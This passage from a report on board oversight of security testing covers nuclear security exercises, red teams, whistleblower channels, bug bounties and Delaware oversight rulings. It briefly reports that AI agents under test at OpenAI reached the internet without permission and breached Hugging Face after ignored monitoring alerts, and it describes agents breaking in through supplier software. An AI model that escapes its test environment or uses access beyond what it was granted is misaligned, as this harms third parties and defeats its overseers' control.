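The programme is also becoming less independent. In April 2026 the commission approved changes that give plants a larger part in writing the scenarios. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to stop running the exercises and instead observe a single one that each plant runs itself. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) argues that the 2026 changes maintain the goals of inspection at about half the cost, while the agency keeps the right to approve scenarios.

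The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticizes the decision. The criticism has historical support, since the industry proposed designing its own tests before the attacks of September 2001. One dissenter, Captain Orrik, called that plan "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford", according to the group's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*. Congress made agency-run exercises a legal requirement in 2005.

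The NRC's own staff also argued against the plan in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), which asked the commission to keep two exercises per inspection because a single one may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. King also reported that the industry is developing a scoring method to cap the difficulty of scenarios, which NRC staff will evaluate before adopting it. The low failure rate comes from exercises that the NRC planned and ran, and the Gujarat evidence is a reason not to assume that plants would report the same rate if they ran the exercises themselves.

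### Outages, leaks and learning to pass

Executives who resist a test on live systems usually warn, with reason, that it could cause an outage. The ECB lists crashes, damage to live systems, and the loss or disclosure of data among the risks of such tests. Testing a copy is safer, but the copy will probably lack the forgotten machines and leftover accounts that real attackers use.

The control group can reduce the danger by checking beforehand that it can restore every system in scope. For the most destructive scenarios, CBEST testers can stop at the point from which they could do the damage. The control group can also stop the test at any time if it fears damage, a power that CREST, which accredits CBEST testers, treats as central to testing live systems. An executive could misuse this power to end a test that is going badly, so the board should see a record of every pause.

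Safety rules also limit what testers can discover. TIBER-EU contracts forbid them to threaten or bribe employees, so a clean result is weak evidence that the organization could stop an engineer bribed by criminals. Testers can partly fill this gap by starting with an ordinary employee's account and seeing what they can access from it.

Threat-led tests also take a lot of staff time. The ECB's estimates for the control team lead add up to about 410 to 950 hours over some sixty weeks. This is one reason firms normally run these tests every three years and still need scans and ordinary penetration tests in between.

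A full test report would help an attacker because it describes routes that worked, so nobody should store it on the network it describes. Regulators therefore use code names for the firms, limit who may hold copies and ask for versions without server names or staff details. The NRC keeps the details of its findings from the public. But management can misuse the same caution to keep bad news from directors, which the Bank of England addresses with contract terms against unnecessary redaction. Directors don't need server names, so they can rely on a summary if their adviser reads the full report on the premises and confirms that the two match.

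Firms may also learn to pass the test without becoming safer. The risk grows when the same testers return with the same scenarios. The Bank of England now strongly encourages firms to change testing companies between CBEST tests and will question those that don't. Under TIBER-EU, the authority may withhold its attestation if the firm warns its defenders about the test. Boards can make the problem worse by tying the security chief's bonus to a clean result, which rewards easy tests. Tying the bonus to fixes that pass a retest gives the chief a reason to want a hard test.

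### What directors should ask for

A committee can get most of what it needs from any red team or large penetration test by asking the testers, and where necessary management, for seven things:

- **Exclusions.** Every system, method and date that management ruled out, with the reason and the name of whoever decided.
- **Repeat findings.** Weaknesses that an earlier test, an audit or the company's own staff had already reported.
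- **Accepted risks.** Known weaknesses that managers chose not to fix, and the estimate of likelihood and harm behind each choice.
- **Time to detection.** The hours between the testers' first entry and the moment a person noticed, then the hours until someone acted, plus the steps that nobody noticed at all.
- **Help and interruptions.** Each leg-up, pause and late grant of access.
- **Unfinished attacks.** What the testers believe they could have reached with another month.
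- **Retest results.** The outcome when someone other than the owner of a repair tries the same route again.

Retesting often changes the assessment of security more than any other step. Suppose a test produces 20 findings and management reports that 18 of them, or 90%, are closed. If a second tester repeats the attacks behind those 18 and five still succeed, the company has fixed 13 findings, or 65%.

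## Staff warnings and outside researchers

Whoever orders an audit or penetration test can narrow its scope. Boards also receive evidence that management didn't order, such as an engineer's email warning a director about the billing server, or a stranger's message that the customer database is open to the internet. Executives can't limit the scope of these warnings, but the warnings may be wrong or half understood, and they arrive only if somebody decides to send them.

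| | Commissioned test | Warning from staff | Report from an outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the subject | Whoever sets the scope | The person who noticed the problem | The researcher, within published rules if they want legal protection |
| What it can uncover | Weaknesses in the agreed systems | Weaknesses, and also who knew of them and what they decided | Mostly weaknesses visible from the internet |
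| How management can weaken it | Narrow it, delay it or edit the report | Ignore, discourage or dismiss the sender | Call it out of scope or delay publication |

A lack of staff warnings is usually weaker evidence than a clean test. Suppose four people know of a serious hidden problem, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 19% (1 − 0.95^4). If twenty people know, it is 64%. A director who began with even odds that such a problem existed should still put the chance at about 45% after a year without reports if four people would know about it, and 26% if twenty would.

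These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a few executives can keep a secret for years. A board can make a warning more likely by making people more willing to speak. If each of the four had a 20% chance of reporting the problem, the chance of a warning would rise from 19% to 59%.

### How a channel reaches the directors

An engineer who finds an unpatched billing server needs a way to tell the directors. The same channel should be open to contractors, suppliers and former employees, who often know as much as she does and have less to lose. An outside company can run the phone line or web form and send the committee its own count of reports received. The committee can compare that count with management's to see whether anyone has removed reports.

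Anonymity is harder to provide for security warnings than for most complaints. If only three people know about a flaw in the billing server, a warning about it could identify the sender. The security team, which may be the subject of the warning, can also usually see which websites staff visit from company laptops. The reporting form should therefore be hosted outside the company's network, and the instructions should tell staff to use their own phones. A numbered mailbox that the sender can check later lets an investigator ask questions without learning the sender's name.

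Whoever reads the warning and decides what to do with it must not report to anyone accused in it. The head of internal audit can take most warnings, but those about the chief executive or the general counsel should go straight to the committee's chair. A live flaw can't wait for the next meeting, so that person also needs a technical adviser who can judge within a day whether engineers should start fixing it, and who can tell them about the flaw without passing on the sender's words.

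An engineer who reports a security problem should be told the outcome, even if she was wrong. If she hears nothing, she may give up or go to a journalist. The committee also needs to know how many warnings arrived, how old the unresolved ones are, and what happened to the people who signed their names. If three of last year's five named senders have left the company, that does not prove retaliation, but directors should ask why they left.

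### What Sarbanes-Oxley and SB 53 require

US law has required a version of this channel at listed companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The audit committee must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, and must let employees submit concerns about "questionable accounting or auditing matters" confidentially and anonymously. The channel's great strength is that the committee is responsible for it, not management, but the law only requires it to cover accounting and auditing. The engineer might be able to report her warning there because the server produces invoices, but an AI researcher worried about stolen model weights would struggle to. Many companies choose to accept other complaints through the same hotline.

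California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models that took effect in January 2026, comes closer to what a board needs. As enacted, it requires a large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports from certain employees. The company must update the sender monthly on its investigation and actions. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors "at least once each quarter". If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share does not apply to that person.

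The wording is stronger than a duty to brief the board, because the company has to share the disclosures themselves, which on a plain reading means more than a count or a summary. It also has gaps:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so the billing engineer falls outside it.
- The employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, that means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Someone who finds that too many colleagues can read research code would have to argue the whole path from there to a disaster.
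- Management may run the process, and officers see the reports along with the directors.
- An accused officer loses the right to be told, but the clause does not forbid anyone to tell them.

A board can close these gaps with a policy that opens the channel to everyone, accepts any security concern and sends reports to the committee before the officers see them. It can also ask to receive urgent reports immediately, since three months is a long time to wait for news of a security problem.

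### OpenAI, 2023–26

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has an unusually long public record of security warnings, though much of it comes from unnamed sources. Early in 2023 a hacker broke into the company's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where staff discussed its technology, as The New York Times reported in July 2024, citing two unnamed people. Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the newspaper, they reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

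Leopold Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that, as a safety researcher at OpenAI, he had written a memo calling the company's protection against foreign spies badly inadequate and had sent it to some board members after a serious security incident. He said that the directors then pressed management about security, and that management gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

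OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says he was told the memo was a major reason. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure, and gave leaking information as the reason. He says the supposed leak was a document about safety preparations that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. The company also rejected his description of its security, and said it had told the board about the 2023 intrusion before he joined. No public ruling settles which account is right.

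Other employees had raised concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on the accounts of five people familiar with the matter. They said that staff took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Their most specific complaint was that anyone who could open a single large store of code could also read details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The store's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it.

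OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and does not keep the model weights in the large store. One of the unnamed sources also said that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. One person told Reuters that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the production engineers onto security infrastructure.

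By then OpenAI had suffered a more serious failure. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes the technical report OpenAI published afterwards. About two months before the breach, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The New York Times reported in September that employees had also sent e-mails before the incident.

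This evidence is much firmer than the anonymous accounts because OpenAI published it against its own interest. It also shows how slow a quarterly report would be. If an employee had filed a warning on the day of the alert, the directors might not have seen it until after the breach.

That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion article, reports that another of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. The third, Jasmine Wang, says she opened an executive's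 e-mail by accident and reported it within minutes.

Koch and his co-writers help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and a company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. The case matters to a board whichever account is true, because evaluators rely partly on what staff tell them, and colleagues who saw the dismissals may now say less. A committee can have its own lawyer review the file before management dismisses anyone who has recently raised a warning or worked with an evaluator.

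### What the directors could have commissioned

There isn't quite enough evidence to conclude that OpenAI's directors heard the warnings and did nothing. Aschenbrenner himself says that directors pressed management, and the company says it has tightened access. Most of the board changed in November 2023, after the directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days, so a warning to the earlier directors may never have reached their successors. Unnamed former employees are also unlikely to know what a board said in private.

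The record shows that years of warnings reached leaders and directors, and that some employees still thought the problems remained. Twitter's directors had also heard plainly about excessive staff access. A warning is itself a claim, so a director who passes it to management and accepts the reply has only one person's word against another's, and management's reply usually sounds better informed.

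The complaint about the code store was easy to check. A reviewer working for the board, perhaps through the safety committee that OpenAI's board set up in 2024, could have compared the list of people able to open each store with the list of people working on each project. If 900 people could read a project with a staff of 60 (invented figures), the directors could have asked about the difference, then asked for the number again six months later.

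That would show who could read the code but not what a thief could learn from it. To find that out, the board could have hired a tester, given him an ordinary engineer's account and an AI agent, and asked him to find the most valuable research details he could in two weeks. The 2023 intrusion suggests a narrower test, in which someone other than the team that fixed it could have tried to get into the messaging system again.

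A scan would not have examined the decision to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, because the tool had worked and people had read the alert. A reviewer from outside the on-call team could take the last twenty alerts that staff closed without stopping anything and judge each one again. If she disagrees with four of those decisions, the committee has learned something about staff judgement that a detection rate doesn't measure.

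### Bug bounties and disclosure rules

Outside researchers report flaws for money, reputation or the public good. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out which systems they may test and how to report what they find, and usually includes a promise not to sue those who follow it. A bug bounty also pays them. Boards benefit because hundreds of researchers may examine the company's systems over years, without contracts that depend on pleasing an executive.

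Management still writes the rules for outside researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, is a fairly typical example from a frontier developer. It covers Anthropic's own internet-facing systems but not those that suppliers run, even under an Anthropic web address. It also excludes physical break-ins, compromises involving an insider, and tricking employees. Researchers must go no further than they need to prove that a flaw exists, and must not keep any data. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but it alone decides whether they did.

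Most of these limits are sensible. A company can't give outsiders permission to attack its suppliers, and it has good reason to forbid them from bribing its staff. But a thief after model weights might well use an employee or a supplier, so a year with few or no bounty reports is no evidence that those routes are closed.

Management also has control over publication. Anthropic's bug-bounty terms support researchers' right to publish but ask them to wait for the company's written confirmation. The wait protects customers while engineers write a fix, but it could also keep an embarrassing flaw quiet. A committee can therefore ask which researchers are waiting for confirmation and how long they have waited.

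Directors can learn more from a bounty programme's rejected reports than from its total. A report that staff closed as "out of scope" may describe a real hole that the rules happened to exclude. Duplicates are useful too. If two researchers search separately, and one finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with 5 in common, a standard estimate of the total number of flaws is

20 × 15 / 5 = 60

If two researchers have found 30 different flaws between them, the overlap in their findings can be used to estimate how many remain, in this case about 30. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both researchers tend to find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so the duplicate reports stay in a closed file unless someone asks for them.

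### Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under twelve hours. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents went through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models among the data they reached.

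Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of these systems, but said that the agents never accessed customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also disputed the headline figure of twelve hours. According to Anthropic, as reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*, Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers' tools, so the twelve hours cover only the successful part.

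The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's, Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the significance for national security, had not fully followed the bug bounty rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that is common to many companies, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

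Both companies have something to gain from their version of events. Cathedral sells security, and Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that investors value it at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies use it. Anthropic has customers and investors to reassure.

Anthropic's directors could act without deciding who behaved better, because both sides accept that an outsider got into internal systems through a supplier's software. The disclosure policy excludes suppliers' systems, so a researcher who followed it strictly would not have tested this route, but an attacker would ignore the policy. The directors could ask for a list of every outside application connected to the company's systems and what each can read, then have someone compare it with the supplier assessments management reported.

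They could also test the most reassuring part of the company's account. Anthropic's spokesperson said that monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" and that the company cut off access the same day. A reviewer could compare the times of the first entry, the first alert, Cathedral's report and the end of its access. She could also check what share of the activity the alerts covered, which would show whether the monitoring caught most of the intrusion or missed most of it until Cathedral reported it.

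In November OpenAI said it would bring outside researchers into a security sprint. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) lists researchers from Cathedral among them. They will probably see far more than they could from outside the company. But OpenAI can shape what they look at, so its board should ask the same questions it would ask about any hired tester, starting with who receives the findings.

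### Sorting the warnings

Executives who dislike these channels say that most warnings are mistaken or self-interested, and they may well be right. An engineer sees only part of the company, a dismissed employee may want a settlement, and a bounty hunter is paid more if the flaw sounds severe. A board that treated every warning as a scandal would waste its time and exhaust its security chief.

Investigating security warnings can still be worthwhile when most of them are wrong. Suppose a company receives 40 warnings a year and only 4 are right. A two-hour first check catches 80% of the real ones and wrongly passes a quarter of the rest, so about 12 warnings go on to a five-day full investigation, and 3 of those are real. In total, the company spends about 70 working days to find three serious problems that its managers had missed or kept quiet, which is about as much work as one thorough internal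 audit.

The first check works best on the part of a warning that records could contradict. Angry people often include a specific claim in a sweeping accusation, and that claim is usually quick to look up.

| The warning as it arrives | The part someone can check | First check |
|---|---|---|
| "Billing doesn't care about security" | A critical flaw has been open for seventy days | The server's update record |
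| "Foreign governments could walk off with our research" | Anyone with access to the code can read unrelated projects | The permission list |
| "Weak business software is a threat to the nation" | Outsiders read Slack messages and salary data | Logs from the suppliers' tools |
| "They fired me for going to the board" | The dismissal came soon after the warning, and others did the same thing and kept their jobs | Dates and personnel files, read by the committee's own lawyer |

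A sender's motive should affect how carefully someone checks the warning and how much weight they give its unsupported parts, but it does not change facts such as whether a server is patched. Motive matters most when the only evidence is the sender's own account of a private conversation. A second person's account helps in that case if they were present for the conversation and did not just hear about it from the sender.

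Directors should prioritize warnings by how much harm the problem would do and how little work it takes to check, more than by how plausible the sender sounds. A far-fetched claim that someone has copied model weights to a personal account may take an hour to disprove, while a believable complaint that the security team has low morale could take months to investigate and might not matter much.

Checking the record first also protects people accused in a warning. If the server turns out to be patched, nobody needs to interview the billing manager or give her name to the board.

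## What courts and regulators expect of directors

Directors have legal duties that govern how they respond to an engineer's warning or an auditor's finding. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets those duties wherever the companies have their offices. Delaware's judges ask little of directors, but some financial regulators ask for much more, including tests on a fixed schedule and checks by people who don't answer to the managers they check.

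### The right to rely on other people

Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on what its officers, employees and board committees tell them. The protection also covers relying on outside experts, as long as the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence.

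A director who reads that 3% of critical vulnerabilities are overdue can therefore rely on that figure without asking how it was counted. She would lose the protection if she knew the figure was wrong, because she would no longer be relying on it in good faith. A penetration tester's own report protects her at least as much as the security chief's summary of it, so a board gives up no legal protection by going to the tester. However, "fully protected" may be an overstatement. The law firm Skadden (2014) argued that a Delaware ruling had exposed a gap in the protection of conscientious directors.

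Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires reasonable diligence, and a duty of loyalty, which includes acting in good faith. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence, but not for bad faith. Charters usually include this protection, and where they do, shareholders who want directors to pay for a security failure must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

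### Caremark and Blue Bell

Lawyers call suits over failed board oversight Caremark claims, after a 1996 case about a health-care company. The judge, William Allen, wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure important information reaches it. He also called failed oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Under later decisions, the plaintiff must show either that the directors set up no system of reporting and controls at all, or that they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it.

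Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, met the first test. Listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread through its factories, and three people died in the 2015 outbreak. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) recounts the shareholder's complaint that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule about which reports managers had to pass on. Managers received ten positive listeria tests in 2014. That year's board minutes mention a good report from the Texas environmental regulator and an outside sanitation audit that "went well", but not listeria.

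An outside laboratory, an outside auditor and government inspectors all checked Blue Bell, but their reports went to management, and the board heard only some of the favorable findings. A lower court dismissed the shareholder's suit as a complaint about how well existing controls worked. The Delaware Supreme Court revived it, because safety manuals and government inspections do not amount to a system for informing the board. The court took the complaint's facts as true and did not decide whether the directors were liable.

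Strine also explained that most boards win because shareholders usually have to concede that the board had a relevant committee, a regular schedule of reports, or outside auditors and consultants. The board only has to "try", as he put it, meaning make a good-faith effort.

### Marriott, 2016–18

The hotel group Marriott bought a rival, Starwood, in September 2016. Hackers had been in Starwood's network since July 2014, and Marriott did not detect them for another two years after the purchase. In November 2018 Marriott announced that the breach had exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests.

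A pension fund sued the directors on the company's behalf. A shareholder who does this must normally ask the board to sue first. The shareholder can skip that step only by showing that at least half the directors could not judge the request fairly, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. The judge decides this from the complaint and the documents it cites, before any witness testifies. The fund had obtained roughly 3,000 pages of company documents, so the ruling gives an unusually full account of what the directors heard.

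Marriott's board ranked cybersecurity as the company's top risk for 2016, but ordered no specific check of Starwood's security before Marriott bought the company. In February 2017 internal audit told the audit committee that Marriott's own cybersecurity needed improvement. Two days later the chief information officer told the full board that Starwood had not required its hotels to meet the payment-card industry's standard or to encrypt card data from end to end. He said work on one of the main gaps would start immediately. Some of his information came from the accounting firm PwC, which Marriott had hired to assess Starwood. The full board next heard about the subject a year later, when the finance chief estimated that Starwood's systems would move to Marriott's standards by September 2019.

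In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), Vice Chancellor Will dismissed a suit against Marriott's directors. The fund had filed its claim about the purchase of Starwood some ten weeks after a three-year limit expired. The directors later received warnings of weak security, but the fund did not show that they knew the company was breaking the law. The payment-card standard, for example, is imposed by banks and card companies through contracts, not by law. The directors had not ignored the warnings either, because managers told them that repairs were under way. Will wrote that the plan was, with hindsight, "probably too slow", but that a flawed effort differs from a deliberate failure to act.

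Marriott's directors had independent evidence of the security problems at Starwood but relied mostly on management's word about the repairs, and Delaware law required no more. In the summer of 2017, a reviewer could have counted how many Starwood systems still fell short of Marriott's standards. The directors would then have learned how slowly the work was going, and a tester searching those systems might have found the hackers.

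### SolarWinds, 2018–20

SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Hackers hid malicious code in its updates, affecting up to 18,000 customers. When SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020, its shares fell almost 40%.

SolarWinds' directors had done far less than Marriott's. According to the complaint, the full board did not discuss cybersecurity once in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack. Two committees shared responsibility for the subject. One received a single briefing, in February 2019, and planned another for January 2020 that never took place. The complaint alleged that the other, the audit committee, never discussed the subject, although the company later produced minutes of a discussion in April 2020. Nobody told either committee that the company had used the password "solarwinds123"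 as early as 2017, even after an outsider reported it to the IT team in November 2019.

In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder suit against SolarWinds directors over the cyberattack disclosed in 2020. Judge Sam Glasscock reasoned that the company had a reporting system, even if it was "subpar", because the two committees responsible for cybersecurity were genuine. He also found that the directors could not have ignored a weak company password in bad faith because they did not know about it. He doubted that a crime by outsiders was closely enough connected to the board's conduct to make directors liable, but left that question open. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in May 2023.

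### Does knowing more make directors more liable?

Marriott's directors won partly because warnings had reached them and they had heard a plan in response. SolarWinds' directors won partly because the warnings had not reached them. A cautious lawyer could conclude that a board is safer not looking. The argument has three steps:

1. A director is liable only if she consciously ignores a problem.
2. She can't consciously ignore a problem she doesn't know about.
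3. An independent test will reveal problems, and the company won't fix all of them.

So commissioning the test can only add to her risk.

The second step is sound, and both rulings support it. The first step leaves out the other kind of claim, brought against Blue Bell's directors because they had no way of finding out about problems. Deliberately avoiding information is also more dangerous than overlooking it. Glasscock found no intent in the SolarWinds papers, but an e-mail in which a director advised against a test because "we'd have to act on it" could show intent. Shareholders can demand board records, as Marriott's did.

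The third step treats a slow repair as no repair. Will noted that a failed attempt to fix a problem generally does not show bad faith. Directors face a real risk of liability when they know the company is breaking the law and do nothing. In an earlier suit, shareholders of the drug maker Abbott Laboratories alleged that its directors had done this.

| Company | What the directors knew | What they did, according to the complaint and company records | Result |
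|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell | Mostly good news | Set up no committee, schedule or reporting rule | Suit went ahead |
| SolarWinds | One general briefing to one committee | Gave two committees the job, with little follow-up | Dismissed |
| Marriott | Specific weaknesses found by auditors and PwC | Heard management's plan, then a progress report a year later | Dismissed |
| Abbott Laboratories | Continuing violations of drug regulations | Failed to correct them | Suit went ahead |

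If Peiter Zatko's account is right, Twitter's directors were more like Abbott's directors than Marriott's, because they did not act on excessive staff access while a federal order required the company to protect users' data.

Directors who intend to act can protect themselves by keeping a dated record of what they asked, who checked and what changed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Board of Directors' Duty of Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2021) similarly suggested that the Marriott ruling should comfort boards that set up reasonable procedures and oversee them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk* (2022) described the SolarWinds dismissal as the second of its kind in a year, so boards that check very little have also escaped liability.

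The argument against commissioning security tests does hold for a director who does not intend to act on the results, because the report is then evidence against her. Test reports can also help customers or regulators who sue the company. But attackers can find a weakness without a written report, and the customers they harm can sue whether or not the board ordered a test.

Delaware law gives directors little reason to check thoroughly, since a working committee and an occasional briefing protect them from damages about as well as a full retest would. But Glasscock wrote that the SolarWinds committees' conduct looked "far from ideal" in hindsight, and Will wrote that governance must evolve as security law does. Both judges relied heavily on the fact that the directors did not know of any law the company was breaking. As security rules become binding, including through new laws aimed at AI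 developers, more audit findings will be evidence of a violation, and directors will face more legal risk if they ignore them.

### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors. In a security statement on its website, SolarWinds said that it used strong passwords and limited staff access to what each job required. The SEC alleged that internal messages contradicted this statement. In 2018 an engineer had described the company's remote-access setup as insecure, and Brown had said in presentations that critical assets were very vulnerable and that access to critical systems was inappropriate.

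Brown was also one of three managers who briefed the board committee in February 2019. According to the Delaware court's summary, they stressed how serious the risks were but described how the company had prevented an attack of that kind. The shareholders' complaint in Delaware did not include the internal company messages that the SEC cited, which probably would not have saved it because they show what managers knew, not what directors knew. The messages do suggest that the committee got a milder account than colleagues were giving one another, although no trial ever tested the SEC's evidence.

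In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and its CISO, including the theory that the duty to keep sound accounting controls extends to security controls such as passwords. A narrow set of fraud claims survived, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had a settlement in principle. That November they agreed to end the case permanently, and the defendants gave up any related claims against the SEC, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025).

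The SEC's dismissal notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says only that the agency was exercising its discretion and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* (2025) notes that this was the SEC's first cybersecurity case to include fraud claims and to name an executive. The firm also found that enforcement had slowed sharply under the new administration, so changed priorities may explain the dismissal better than any weakness in the evidence.

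Directors can have the company's public security claims compared with its internal records, as the SEC does, before anyone sues. An internal auditor can check each sentence on the company's public security page for supporting records and for contradictions in the security team's risk reports. If nobody can support a sentence, the company should remove it that week.

### The SEC's disclosure rule

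The rule in Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (2023) has two main parts. The first, Item 1.05, requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, companies must make that decision promptly. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact.

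The second part, Item 106, requires a company to describe in its annual report how it manages security risks, whether it uses outside assessors or auditors, which directors oversee those risks and how those directors learn about them. The SEC had also proposed making companies disclose which directors have security expertise, but dropped that from the final rule.

The SEC's Item 106 is useful to a board mainly because it requires the company to describe how directors get their information about cybersecurity risks. A committee that reads the draft disclosure may find that all of this information comes through the security chief. The rule does not require anyone to verify that information, and companies don't have to publish what their assessors found.

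SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks the SEC to rescind Item 106, and Gharia (2026), in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, reports that the five financial trade associations behind the letter want Item 1.05 rescinded too. If the SEC keeps the two items, the associations would accept much narrower versions, with legal protection for companies' statements about the future. One long-standing objection is that quick disclosure helps criminals. In November 2023, shortly before the incident rule took effect, a ransomware gang reported one of its victims to the SEC for not disclosing the attack.

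The letter responded to SEC chairman Atkins, who asked in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* for comments by 13 April 2026 on how to cut disclosures that are immaterial to investors. The agency has started with executives' pay, proposing new rules in November, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). The cybersecurity rule still appears to be in force in late 2026, but its future is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026) reported that, at the start of the year, lawyers still expected the SEC to scrutinise what companies say about security.

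### Four more demanding regimes

Financial regulators require more than disclosure. New York's Department of Financial Services applies its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, to the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. CPS 234, a standard from Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, has applied to banks, insurers and pension funds since 2019. The UK government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice, published in April 2025, is voluntary, but it is written for directors of medium and large organisations in every industry.

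| Regime | Who must check | How often | Independent of management? | What reaches the board | What reaches the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Part 500 | Qualified testers, plus auditors at the largest firms | Penetration tests yearly; audits as the firm's risk assessment requires | Auditors must be free of managers' influence; testers may be ordinary staff | A written report from the security chief at least yearly, and prompt news of material problems | A yearly statement that the firm complied or did not, signed by its top executive and security chief; incidents within 72 hours |
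| EU, DORA | Internal auditors and testers | Tests of critical systems yearly; audits regularly; threat-led tests about every three years at selected firms | Required of both, though testers may be employees | Audit plans to approve, and a yearly report on lessons from tests and incidents | Major incidents, normally within a day; a summary of threat-led findings; the yearly risk review on request |
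| Australia, CPS 234 | Specialist testers and internal audit | As the risks require, with a yearly review of the testing programme | Testers must be functionally independent, but may be employees | Test results showing weaknesses that the firm can't fix promptly, though these may go to senior managers instead | Serious incidents within 72 hours; serious weaknesses that the firm can't fix promptly, within 10 business days |
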